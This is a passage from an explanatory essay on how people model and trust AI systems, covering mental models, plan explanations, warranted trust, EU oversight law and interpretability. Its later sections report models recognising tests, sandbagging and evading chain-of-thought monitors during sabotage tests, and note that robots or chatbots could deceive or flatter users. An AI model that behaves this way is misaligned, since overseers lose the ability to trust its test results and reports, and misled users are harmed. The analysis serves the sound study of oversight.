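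The study also covers only one-off decisions and gives more evidence about beliefs than about goals. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt specified the goal through a threshold, a set of costs or a bet. The results therefore can't show what a model pursues when nobody states the goal, or whether it keeps to a stated goal through a long task. And a belief that predicts a model's decisions may still be false. If a model estimates a 2% chance of kidney disease, a doctor can predict that it will advise against a test, but she doesn't learn whether the patient is ill.

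### When correct predictions are not enough

Dennett thought it made no difference whether a computer really has beliefs or goals, because the chess player does the same calculation whether they call what is in the computer "beliefs" or "information". For him, the test was whether the predictions came true. Datteri notes that few studies of robots ask whether people believe robots really have minds, and suggests that Dennett's attitude may be one reason.

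Dennett's answer is enough for the chess player, who needs only to predict the machine's next move. It is less helpful to someone deciding how to treat a machine. Two people may predict that a chatbot will reply sympathetically, but if only one of them thinks it cares about her, the other lacks that reason to confide in it.

People can also explain away evidence that their view is mistaken. Dennett observed that when someone acts unexpectedly, we first suppose that they hadn't heard something or wanted something else, and only later question whether they are rational. This usually works with people. But a user whose coding assistant deletes the wrong file may decide that it misunderstood the request, and spend an hour rewording it when the wording didn't cause the fault. The psychologist B. F. Skinner distrusted explanations by belief and desire because, on Dennett's account, they are too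 easy to fit to any result. Dennett replied that people can use beliefs and desires to make predictions in advance, then check them. Smolin and Wilder did this with the responses they held back, but ordinary users seldom do.

A more serious difficulty is that different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. A passenger who has ridden only on empty highways can predict the car correctly every day and still not know whether it will brake or cut in when the road is busy. Huang and colleagues could search more than 21,000 road situations for the ones that would reveal the car's goal because they had set the weights in that goal themselves. The developers of a language model can't look up its goal in this way. They know what they meant it to do, which Lee and See count as one basis for trust, but training may have produced something slightly different.

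A chatbot that aims to help its users and one that aims to please them would answer most questions the same way. Their answers would differ when the truth was unwelcome, as it might have been for the man who asked ChatGPT about his impulse purchases. He could recognise flattery because he already suspected that the purchases were unwise. But someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may not know enough to tell an honest yes from a flattering one.

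## The view that people and machines need models of each other

People and a machine can share a goal and still work together badly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment in which two people and a computer program worked as a crew to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The program could exchange messages with the people in restricted everyday language, but it did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The people adopted the program's habits, and eventually coordination broke down across the whole crew.

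Teaching the two people more about the program could have led them to ask earlier, but the program still would not have offered what they needed before they asked. On this view, the machine needs a model of the people it works with, just as they need a model of the machine. Supporters base this on research into human teams, whose members often meet each other's needs without being asked.

### Shared mental models in human teams

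Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that a team works better when its members have similar mental models, because each can then predict what the others will do and need. According to a review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), they suggested that each member may hold as many as four:

- a model of the task, including its procedures and possible outcomes
- a model of the equipment and how it works
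- a model of the other members, including their habits and beliefs
- a model of how the team interacts, including who does what and who talks to whom

Later researchers often reduce these to a task model and a team model. Lim and Klein (2006) explain that similar models should help most when time is short and people have little chance to talk. A crew with plenty of time can discuss what each member is about to do.

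Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) tested the idea in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, once for the task and once for the team. The researchers then measured how strongly the two partners' ratings correlated.

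Pairs with more similar task models worked together better and performed better on later missions, and so did pairs with more similar team models. Teamwork fully accounted for the link with performance, so similar models seemed to help only by improving teamwork, as the theory predicts. But the researchers measured how similar the models were and did not control it, so something else about the pairs, such as how well they got on, could have contributed. Cannon-Bowers and Salas also co-wrote the paper. Lim and Klein later found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in 71 military combat teams.

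### Agreeing and being right

Two people can agree with each other and both be wrong, so researchers measure the similarity and the accuracy of mental models separately. Suppose a pilot and a navigator both answer ten questions about their mission. They give the same answer to eight, and six of those answers are correct. Each is right on one of the other two questions, so they agree on eight questions but each has only seven correct answers.

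| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Questions they answer the same way | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | Questions each person gets right | 7 of 10 for each |
| Knowledge distribution | Questions at least one of them gets right | 8 of 10 |

Other measures account for team members having different jobs. A researcher can test the pilot only on flying, or test how well the pilot knows the navigator's job. In one set of studies that the 2022 review cites, team members learned more about each other's jobs over time, and teams whose members did so performed better.

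Similar models are enough where any convention will do, such as passing on the right in a corridor, but questions with a right answer, such as how slowly an aircraft can fly, also require accurate models. Researchers disagree about whether the definition of shared models should include accuracy. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled earlier studies to find out how best to measure shared models, and left out those that did not compare team members' models with each other.

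Accuracy becomes more important when one member is a machine. Two people can each adjust until their expectations match, but engineers set much of a machine's behavior in advance, such as the commands it accepts or the order in which it takes turns. The person then has to learn the correct expectations, and the 2022 review concludes that similarity is no longer a sufficient measure. For this fixed behavior, the view is close to Heymann and Degani's requirement of a correct user model.

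The review also found that an AI system built for a particular task generally has nothing like a team model. It may represent the task well but make no inferences about the person using it, unless its designers add that ability. Measuring what a machine expects of people is also hard, because most methods were designed for humans. A system that only recognises objects in photographs can't answer a questionnaire. Current language models can, but researchers have to check that the answers match the model's behaviour, as Smolin and Wilder did with stated probabilities.

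When the review appeared, no study had measured a shared model between people and AI and linked it to better team performance. One experiment had measured shared understanding only by asking people to rate it. Another had given several robots a common model and tested them with a human partner, but had not measured the human's model. The evidence for shared models was therefore much stronger for human teams than for teams that include machines.

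### Explaining a plan by correcting the person's model

A machine that has a model of the person can use it to choose what to explain. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for robots that plan their actions. A robot's plan may be the best one according to its own model but look wrong to a person whose model is different. Justifying the plan from the robot's model alone won't help that person, so the robot should give them the facts that make the plan look right. The researchers call this model reconciliation.

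Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building for an injured man. A commander outside follows it on a map drawn before the building collapsed. On her map, the quickest way to the man is the north corridor, which takes 4 minutes. The robot instead sets off down the south corridor, which takes 6. The robot's map contains four facts that hers does not:

- Rubble blocks the north corridor.
- A wall has fallen, opening a 3-minute route through a storeroom.
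- The storeroom floor has collapsed, so nothing can cross it.
- A door in another wing has jammed.

In this example, let C(π, M) be the number of minutes plan π takes according to model M, and let C\*(M) be the number of minutes the fastest plan takes in that model. Let R be the robot's model and H the commander's. The robot's plan π is the fastest in its own model, because C(π, R) = C\*(R) = 6. It looks wrong to the commander because C(π, H) = 6 but C\*(H) = 4.

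An explanation is a set of changes that turns H into an updated model H′. It is complete if C(π, H′) = C\*(H′), meaning the commander can find no plan better than π. Every change must also agree with R, so the robot cannot cite an obstacle that doesn't exist. The method looks for the smallest complete explanation, which here is the single fact that rubble blocks the north corridor.

Unfortunately, an explanation this short can stop working when the commander learns something else.

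| Facts added to the commander's map | Quickest route on her map | Does the robot's route look best? |
|---|---|---|
| None | North corridor, 4 minutes | No |
| Rubble | South corridor, 6 minutes | Yes |
| Rubble and fallen wall | Storeroom, 3 minutes | No |
| Rubble and collapsed floor | South corridor, 6 minutes | Yes |
| All four | South corridor, 6 minutes | Yes |

If a firefighter mentions the fallen wall, the commander will wonder why the robot didn't go through the storeroom. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that will remain valid whatever else the person later learns from the robot's model. Here, that explanation is the rubble and the collapsed floor, and the robot never has to mention the jammed door.

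The missing facts can also concern the robot itself. The researchers give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may fall over. An operator who doesn't know this will think the tucking is unnecessary. Telling the operator that the robot can move only with its arm tucked makes the plan look right. It also gives the operator a small piece of a device model when it becomes useful.

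How much the method shortens an explanation depends on the problem. In tests where the researchers deleted random parts of the human's model, the smallest explanation for a simulated rover needed only one or two of the ten missing facts, while a delivery problem needed four or five of five. The search also gets much slower as the models differ more. In one set of problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three facts, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

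The method also assumes that the robot already has an accurate copy of the person's model, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Neither is likely in an emergency. Several explanations may tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

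### Testing explanations with people

In a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) first asked students to play the robot. The students had to mark changes on a teammate's outdated map to show that a route was correct and the best available. Twelve students received only that instruction and mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. People therefore seem able to explain plans this way, but they may not keep the explanation short unless they have a reason to.

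In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. This doesn't show that their trust was calibrated. The robot never proposed a route it couldn't follow, so people had no chance to learn when to distrust it.

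A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that already looks right to the person. The study compared this approach with two others:

| How the robot chose its route | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best in its own model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise between the two models | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the person's model | 0 | 16 |

Meeting people's expectations made the routes almost three times as costly as the best ones, though this comparison is rough because the three approaches weren't tested on exactly the same maps. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their own map, perhaps because they found the route hard to check or did not want to risk losing points.

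### Swapping roles with a robot

The robot in the corridor example changes what the person believes. In cross-training, members of human teams swap jobs to learn about each other's work. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) adapts this method so that both the person and the robot can adjust.

The researchers recruited 36 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a simple job in which each person placed screws in three positions and a robot called Abbie drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted Abbie to drill each one straight away. They asked for each person's preference and then deliberately started Abbie with a different routine.

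Everyone trained with a virtual version of the robot. Half of them alternated between two phases:

1. The person placed screws and the robot drilled. The robot used what it observed to update T(s, a, s′), its estimate of the probability that the work would go from state s to state s′ after it took action a. Since the outcome depended on what the person did next, T was in effect the robot's model of the person.
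2. They swapped jobs, and the person showed how to drill. Each time the person took action a in state s, the program added a fixed amount to R(s, a), the value the robot gave to that action. The robot then worked out a new routine from T and R.

The other half always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Such ratings are a standard way to train a machine by reward. Afterwards, everyone chose what they and the robot should do at each stage of the job and then did the job with the real robot.

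| Measure | Swapped jobs | Gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling actions that matched the person's choices | 96% | 75% |
| Time both were moving at once | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Time the person waited | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Time the robot waited | 4.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Agreement that "Abbie is trustworthy", from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 3.00 |

Nikolaidis and Shah report that people who had swapped jobs with the robot, Abbie, spent 41% less time waiting, but their averages give a reduction of 29%. These times come from the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty about what the person would do next also fell further in the group that swapped.

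The higher trust was probably deserved, since Abbie did more of what these people wanted. But the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from better mutual understanding. Someone who demonstrates the job gives the robot more information than someone who rates each action, so the robot may simply have learned more. The measure of agreement has the same weakness, because it would rise if the robot adapted to the person, even if the person learned nothing about the robot. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group who demonstrate the drilling without believing they are swapping jobs, and by asking everyone to predict what the robot will do rather than say what it should do.

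The researchers did not compare how quickly the two groups finished the job, because that depended mainly on the method each person preferred. A robot that learns someone's preferred method will follow it even if another would be faster. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015), in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, suggest that the measure of uncertainty could also be used to detect mistakes, since a sudden rise could be a sign that the person has made one.

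### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Researchers who apply this work to machines often call the machine a teammate, but others think the word is misleading. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that teammates need, so people may distrust and reject them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word encourages designers to make machines that imitate people. He would rather they build powerful tools that people control and take responsibility for.

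The National Academies committee defends the word. It defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and work towards a particular goal. In the committee's opinion, a teammate doesn't have to be human or humanlike, since a dog can belong to such a team. The word also doesn't mean that people give up control, since team members can have different amounts of authority. The committee agrees with the critics that giving an AI system humanlike features is misleading.

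Under the committee's definition, a robot can be a teammate without the qualities that Groom and Nass found missing. Dogs work well with people by learning how people behave, apparently without a theory of what people think. However, the committee doesn't know how well a machine could work with people in this way, and lists this among seven gaps in the research. Another gap is whether models of human teams, or of teams of people and animals, suit teams that include AI. This uncertainty weakens the committee's argument that designers can rely on more than three decades of research on teamwork.

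The committee recommends research on two subjects. One is the skills an AI system would need in long-term teams that are spread across different places and change as the work changes. They include offering useful information before anyone asks, which the program in the aircraft experiment failed to do. The other is whether AI could coordinate a team by choosing its members, detecting conflicting goals and passing messages to the right person. The aircraft research provides some early support for this, since it also found that a program designed to coordinate well could subtly coach the people it worked with.

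Part of the dispute is about how the word "teammate" affects people's expectations. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same machine and calling it a teammate to one group and a tool to the other. Chen and colleagues came close to such a test with their videos about language models, but they used the word "companion", which suggests friendship more than joint work, so "teammate" might have a different effect.

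### When a machine fits itself to false beliefs

A machine that does what people expect may leave them with a mistaken view of it. Suppose the commander wrongly believes her robot can't climb stairs. If the robot avoids stairs to match her expectations, it takes longer routes, and she never learns that she could send it to the upper floor. Short explanations can also leave mistakes in place. The robot had no reason to mention the jammed door, but if the commander later sends a rescuer to that wing, the rescuer may need to know about it.

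Chakraborti and colleagues can reply that no useful explanation tells people everything. They point out that doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A commander who has to read about every jammed door may miss something urgent. This is a good defence of leaving out facts that won't matter, but somebody has to judge which facts won't. The method selects facts using only the plan that the robot is explaining, so it can't account for the door's importance to the next rescuer.

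A more serious problem arises if the robot is wrong. Suppose its sensors mistake thick smoke for rubble. The commander's map correctly shows an open corridor, but the robot's explanation convinces her that it is blocked. The robot's plan now looks best to her, so the explanation is complete by the method's definition, even though her original route was faster.

Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to correct the robot's model, but they don't develop this part of the method. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes instead that the person's questions add restrictions to the planning problem. The commander could ask what would happen if the robot had to use the north corridor. If the planner reported that no such route exists, she would know which assumption to check.

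Chakraborti and colleagues also note that a robot could deceive people if its designers dropped the rule that every change must agree with the robot's own model. A false explanation could make a plan look just as good as a true one. Designers can enforce the rule in a robot whose model is a list of facts, but a language model has no such list to compare with its statements to the user.

A detailed model of the user could help a chatbot correct the user's false beliefs, or flatter the user more persuasively. The commander can send someone to look at the corridor, but a user who can't check the chatbot's advice has to depend on someone who can.

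## The view that most people can rely on others' tests and inspections

Airline passengers don't know how an autopilot works or when it fails. They rely on the engineers who tested the aircraft, the officials who certified it and the pilots who fly it. On this view, most people can use AI in the same way. They need good grounds for trusting a machine, but they can get those grounds from other people's tests and inspections without learning how the machine works.

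The best-known comparison is with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people should judge medical AI by a similar standard. *"Just" accuracy?*, an article on AI and fairness in medicine, quotes his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace there. Doctors often know that a treatment helps without knowing why. London thinks accuracy, supported by empirical evidence, matters most in a decision based on AI.

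A doctor who prescribes such a drug still knows from clinical trials which patients it helps, at what dose and with what side effects. London therefore argues for relying on a record of success and failure compiled by others instead of knowledge of the mechanism. For AI, that record can go out of date quickly. A factory can make the same tablet for years, but a developer may replace an AI system with a version that makes different errors, as in the updates that Bansal and colleagues studied.

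### Knowledge from a process nobody can follow

A weather simulation carries out more calculations than anyone could check in a lifetime, yet forecasters seem to learn something from it. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, analyse this opacity in terms of justification. To justify the result, a person would have to be able to reach and survey the steps of the calculation, and nobody can do that with a large simulation.

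Durán and Formanek reply with a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the person can explain the process. Someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree outside without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and suggest that much of it also applies to other uses of computers, provided there are suitable ways to establish that the process is reliable.

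That condition is easier to meet for weather forecasts than for a chatbot's legal advice, because forecasters can check each forecast against the next day's weather.

Reliability also depends on which cases the tester groups together, a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. The factory inspector's machine was accurate overall but got half the plastic parts wrong. When it judges a plastic part, the process it uses is reliable if described as "judging parts" but unreliable if described as "judging plastic parts". Someone who relies on another person's tests has to hope that the tester chose the right description.

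### When trust is warranted

People can trust a good system for a bad reason. A wealthy company may build an accurate system and also give it a polished interface. Someone who trusts the system because of its interface would trust it just as much if it were inaccurate. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this trust unwarranted, even though it does no harm while the system works.

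In their account, people trust a system to keep a particular contract, which is any behaviour they count on, such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. The system is trustworthy if it is able to keep the contract, and trust is warranted if that ability is what causes it. They propose a way to check:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse at keeping the contract.
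3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes when the system changes, the more of that trust is warranted. If people rate their trust at 6 out of 7, and still rate it at 6 after engineers halve the system's accuracy, their trust must be based on something other than its accuracy.

An airline passenger would probably fail this test if the experimenters changed only the aircraft, because she can't see a worn part. Her trust depends on the aircraft's condition indirectly, through inspectors who will ground it if they find a serious fault. When inspectors or certifying officials overlook a danger, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, she has no warning.

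Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust, one of which is the system's reasoning. They call trust from this source intrinsic. It requires that the person understand how the system really reaches its decisions, and that this reasoning match their idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree for diagnosing a disease may be easy to follow, but someone with no medical knowledge can't tell whether its questions are the right ones. So showing everyone the mechanism would not give everyone warranted trust.

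Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses. It requires both the system and the evaluation to be trustworthy. The evidence can take three forms, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion of the system | People without expertise can use it | They have to judge whether the expert deserves trust |
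| Results from real use | The cases are realistic | Nobody controls which cases arise, and the right answers may be unknown |
| Test sets, which are prepared cases with known answers | Testers can check one contract, such as equal accuracy for two racial groups | The cases may differ from those in real use |

An evaluation can mislead if the test cases are labeled with wrong answers, if the world has changed since the test, or if the score doesn't measure what people care about. The last problem is hard to solve for fairness, for example, because researchers have several formal measures of it, each covering a different aspect, and no system can satisfy all of them. A user who hears that a system passed a fairness test learns little without knowing which measure the testers used.

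### Decisions that need reasons

Even a perfect record of accuracy may not satisfy someone who loses out from a decision. *"Just" accuracy?* disagrees with London, arguing that fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and a system ranks one patient above another. The second patient's family may accept that the system predicts survival better than any doctor, but still want to know whether it counted his disability against him, so that they can challenge the decision.

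*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a related problem in disputes over treatment that doctors think can no longer help. Research consistently finds that a lack of openness about why doctors want to stop is a major contributor to these disputes. Families want to know whether the reason is that the treatment would fail or that the hospital wants to save resources. The article discusses the reply that an AI system's greater accuracy might make up for its opacity, since human doctors can give reasons but may predict less well.

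London's argument is therefore strongest where everyone wants the same thing, such as an accurate diagnosis. In disputes, people may also need reasons, some of which a hospital can give without examining the machine. It can explain what it asked the system to predict and why it ranks patients by that prediction. But if a patient's family wants to know how the system used the patient's disability, somebody has to investigate the system itself.

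### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk while they are in use, so organisations can't rely entirely on tests done before those systems go on sale. The Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act sets out what providers must tell deployers about a system. The system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy as established by tests, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

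The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the overseers need. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
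- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

None of this requires overseers to know the system's parts or how they connect. The law mainly requires them to know where the system works, where it fails, and what it is doing now. They must also know something about themselves, which knowledge of the machine can't provide.

The 2021 proposal, which *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes, would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Lawmakers later softened this wording. The adopted version is more realistic, since nobody could honestly claim such understanding of a large learned system, but it leaves more room for argument about how much understanding is enough.

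These requirements do not apply yet. According to the amending law of 8 July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they take effect on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk because it belongs to certain regulated products

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally do not have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

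Argentina, South Africa and some other countries already require human involvement in automated decisions, though less specifically. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the question of how to define effective oversight. An overseer may read every instruction and still approve a wrong answer. An organisation could test overseers by adding known errors to the work they review and counting how many they catch. The results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate of training.

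### When a system behaves differently in tests

Overseers get most of their information about a system's limits from the provider's tests, and users depend on those tests even more. The tests are a guide only if the system behaves the same way outside testing, and it might not for two main reasons.

One way tests can fall short is that the testers never tried the situation in which the system fails. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter people extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. The example is fair, though Goodfire sells tools for looking inside AI models and so has an interest in showing that outside tests fall short.

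The other reason is that a language model may pick up signs that a request comes from a test and respond differently, which a drug in a trial can't do. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that it had risen in models trained to stop acting covertly. The models' written reasoning mentioned more often after the training that they might be in a test. This makes the improvement in their behaviour harder to interpret, because some of it may appear only in tests.

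Evaluation awareness can make a clean test result much weaker evidence. Suppose a system would leak private data in 1% of real requests. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that 1,000 test requests produce no leak is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the system leaks in fewer than 1% of requests. Now suppose it recognises 900 of the requests as tests and never leaks in those. Only the other 100 can reveal the problem, and the chance that they all come back clean, giving the testers the same perfect score, is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

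Newer evidence shows that a model can do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, could sandbag without being caught when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitoring. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reassuring if the model can underperform on purpose.

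### Specialists who look inside

If behaviour in tests can mislead, someone may have to examine the machine itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He compares looking for deceit from the outside to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them. Their answers may tell the questioner something, but they are obviously unreliable. He wants specialists to have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

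The methods for doing this are called interpretability. Amodei describes how researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere developed them:

1. They looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. In image models they found some, such as a neuron for cars, but most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons.
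2. They used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that each match a clearer concept. These combinations are called features, and one of them stands for "genres of music that express discontent".
3. They strengthened or weakened features to see what changed. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.
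4. They traced how features affect one another, in groups called circuits. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

Like the map of the phaser bank, a circuit shows a specialist which parts affect which others. Kieras and Bovair's map covered the whole panel, whereas Anthropic's researchers may have found no more than about 3% of the concepts in one medium-sized model. They found over 30 million features, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The researchers also use an AI system to work out what the features mean, so the specialists themselves depend partly on a machine's interpretations.

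Amodei reports an experiment that tested whether such methods can find a hidden fault. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

This is encouraging, because the red team knew the answer and could check what the blue teams found. But the blue teams knew there was something to find, while an auditor of a real model doesn't know that and has to decide when to stop looking. The result also doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since teams can study a model's behaviour as well.

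Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. He also opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

### Why inspection may miss things

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so he has no obvious reason to play down the field's value. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that current lines of research, whether or not they look inside a model, will not produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence.

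One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find a circuit for deception have learned something definite, but if they find none, they may have missed one. He asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule one out.

In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that researchers' descriptions of features can be slightly wrong, so a part they think they understand may carry information they haven't noticed. Many pieces that make sense individually could also combine to do something unexpected. Another participant doubted that any explanation so far accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model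 it covered.

Using several checks helps only if they miss different things. Suppose a test and an inspection each catch 80% of deceptive models. If their failures are unrelated, 4% will get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if both miss the same models, 20% will. A very capable model that knew about both methods might find ways around both, bringing the figure closer to 20%.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei wants to use scans of a model's inner workings alongside other methods, and Nanda expects such scans to add some reliability. They mainly disagree about whether inspection can become dependable enough for specialists to declare a very powerful model safe.

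By December 2025 Nanda's team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for work that researchers can check on today's models. It drew on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, in which a simple method that changes the network's internal activity as it runs worked better than more complex ones. Researchers could use such a method to weaken whatever inside the model responds to signs of a test, then see whether the model still behaves well. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on AI, that he had become a convert to probes, simple tools for detecting particular information inside a network.

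### Reading a model's written reasoning

Specialists can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This takes much less effort than tracing circuits because the text is usually in ordinary language. It is useful only while the text shows what affects the model's actions, and OpenAI's latest results suggest that chains of thought are becoming less informative.

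OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card, a document about its safety, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial".

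OpenAI gave reasons not to overstate this. The findings came largely from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, and the company saw no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But that judgment rests partly on evaluations, which are harder to trust when monitors can miss what a model is doing. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

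Design choices could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some safety experts were alarmed that Astra used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before the model writes anything. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought readable.

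### Who needs which knowledge

People can divide between them the knowledge needed to work with a machine and trust it. For example, when a hospital has a system that predicts which patients will return, a nurse who uses the predictions to plan follow-up calls needs to know much less about the system than the people who decide whether the hospital should have it.

| Role | What the person needs to know | Main source |
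|---|---|---|
| User | What the system is for, and which patients or decisions it is unsuitable for | The hospital's instructions |
| Overseer | Where it fails, what it is doing now, how to stop it, and how easily people over-rely on it | The provider's test results and the hospital's own records |
| Auditor | Whether the tests resemble real use, and enough about the inside to look for problems they could miss | Access to the system, its test data and, where possible, its internal workings |
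| Developer | How the system was built and trained, and what each change does to its behaviour | Design records, experiments and the auditor's findings |

The developer knows the most about the structure, but the auditor can't rely on the developer for a complete explanation of it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that even experts may be unable to say how the training data produced the network's weights.

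The arrangement also depends on findings reaching the people who need them. If the auditor finds that the system does badly on patients with kidney disease, the overseer needs a plain warning, and the nurse needs a rule about what to do with those patients. Neither needs to know which circuit caused the errors. But if the finding stays in a technical file, the nurse will go on trusting the system where it fails.

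Many people use AI without an institution, such as a hospital, to oversee it. Someone who lets a coding assistant change files on a home computer, for example, is its only overseer. The developer and outside auditors can test the assistant in general, but they can't see which of that person's files have no backup.

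## Whether explanations of a learned system help people decide when to rely on it

Someone who uses a coding assistant has to decide whether to accept each change it proposes. The assistant often gives a reason, for example that the file to be deleted is an unused copy. If understanding how a machine works helps people judge when to trust it, such reasons should help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same advice with and without an explanation and counting how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong.

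### A model with its workings on show

The simplest case is a model small enough to show people in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some people saw the weights, while others saw a "black box" that showed only the predicted price. The predictions were almost always the same for everyone.

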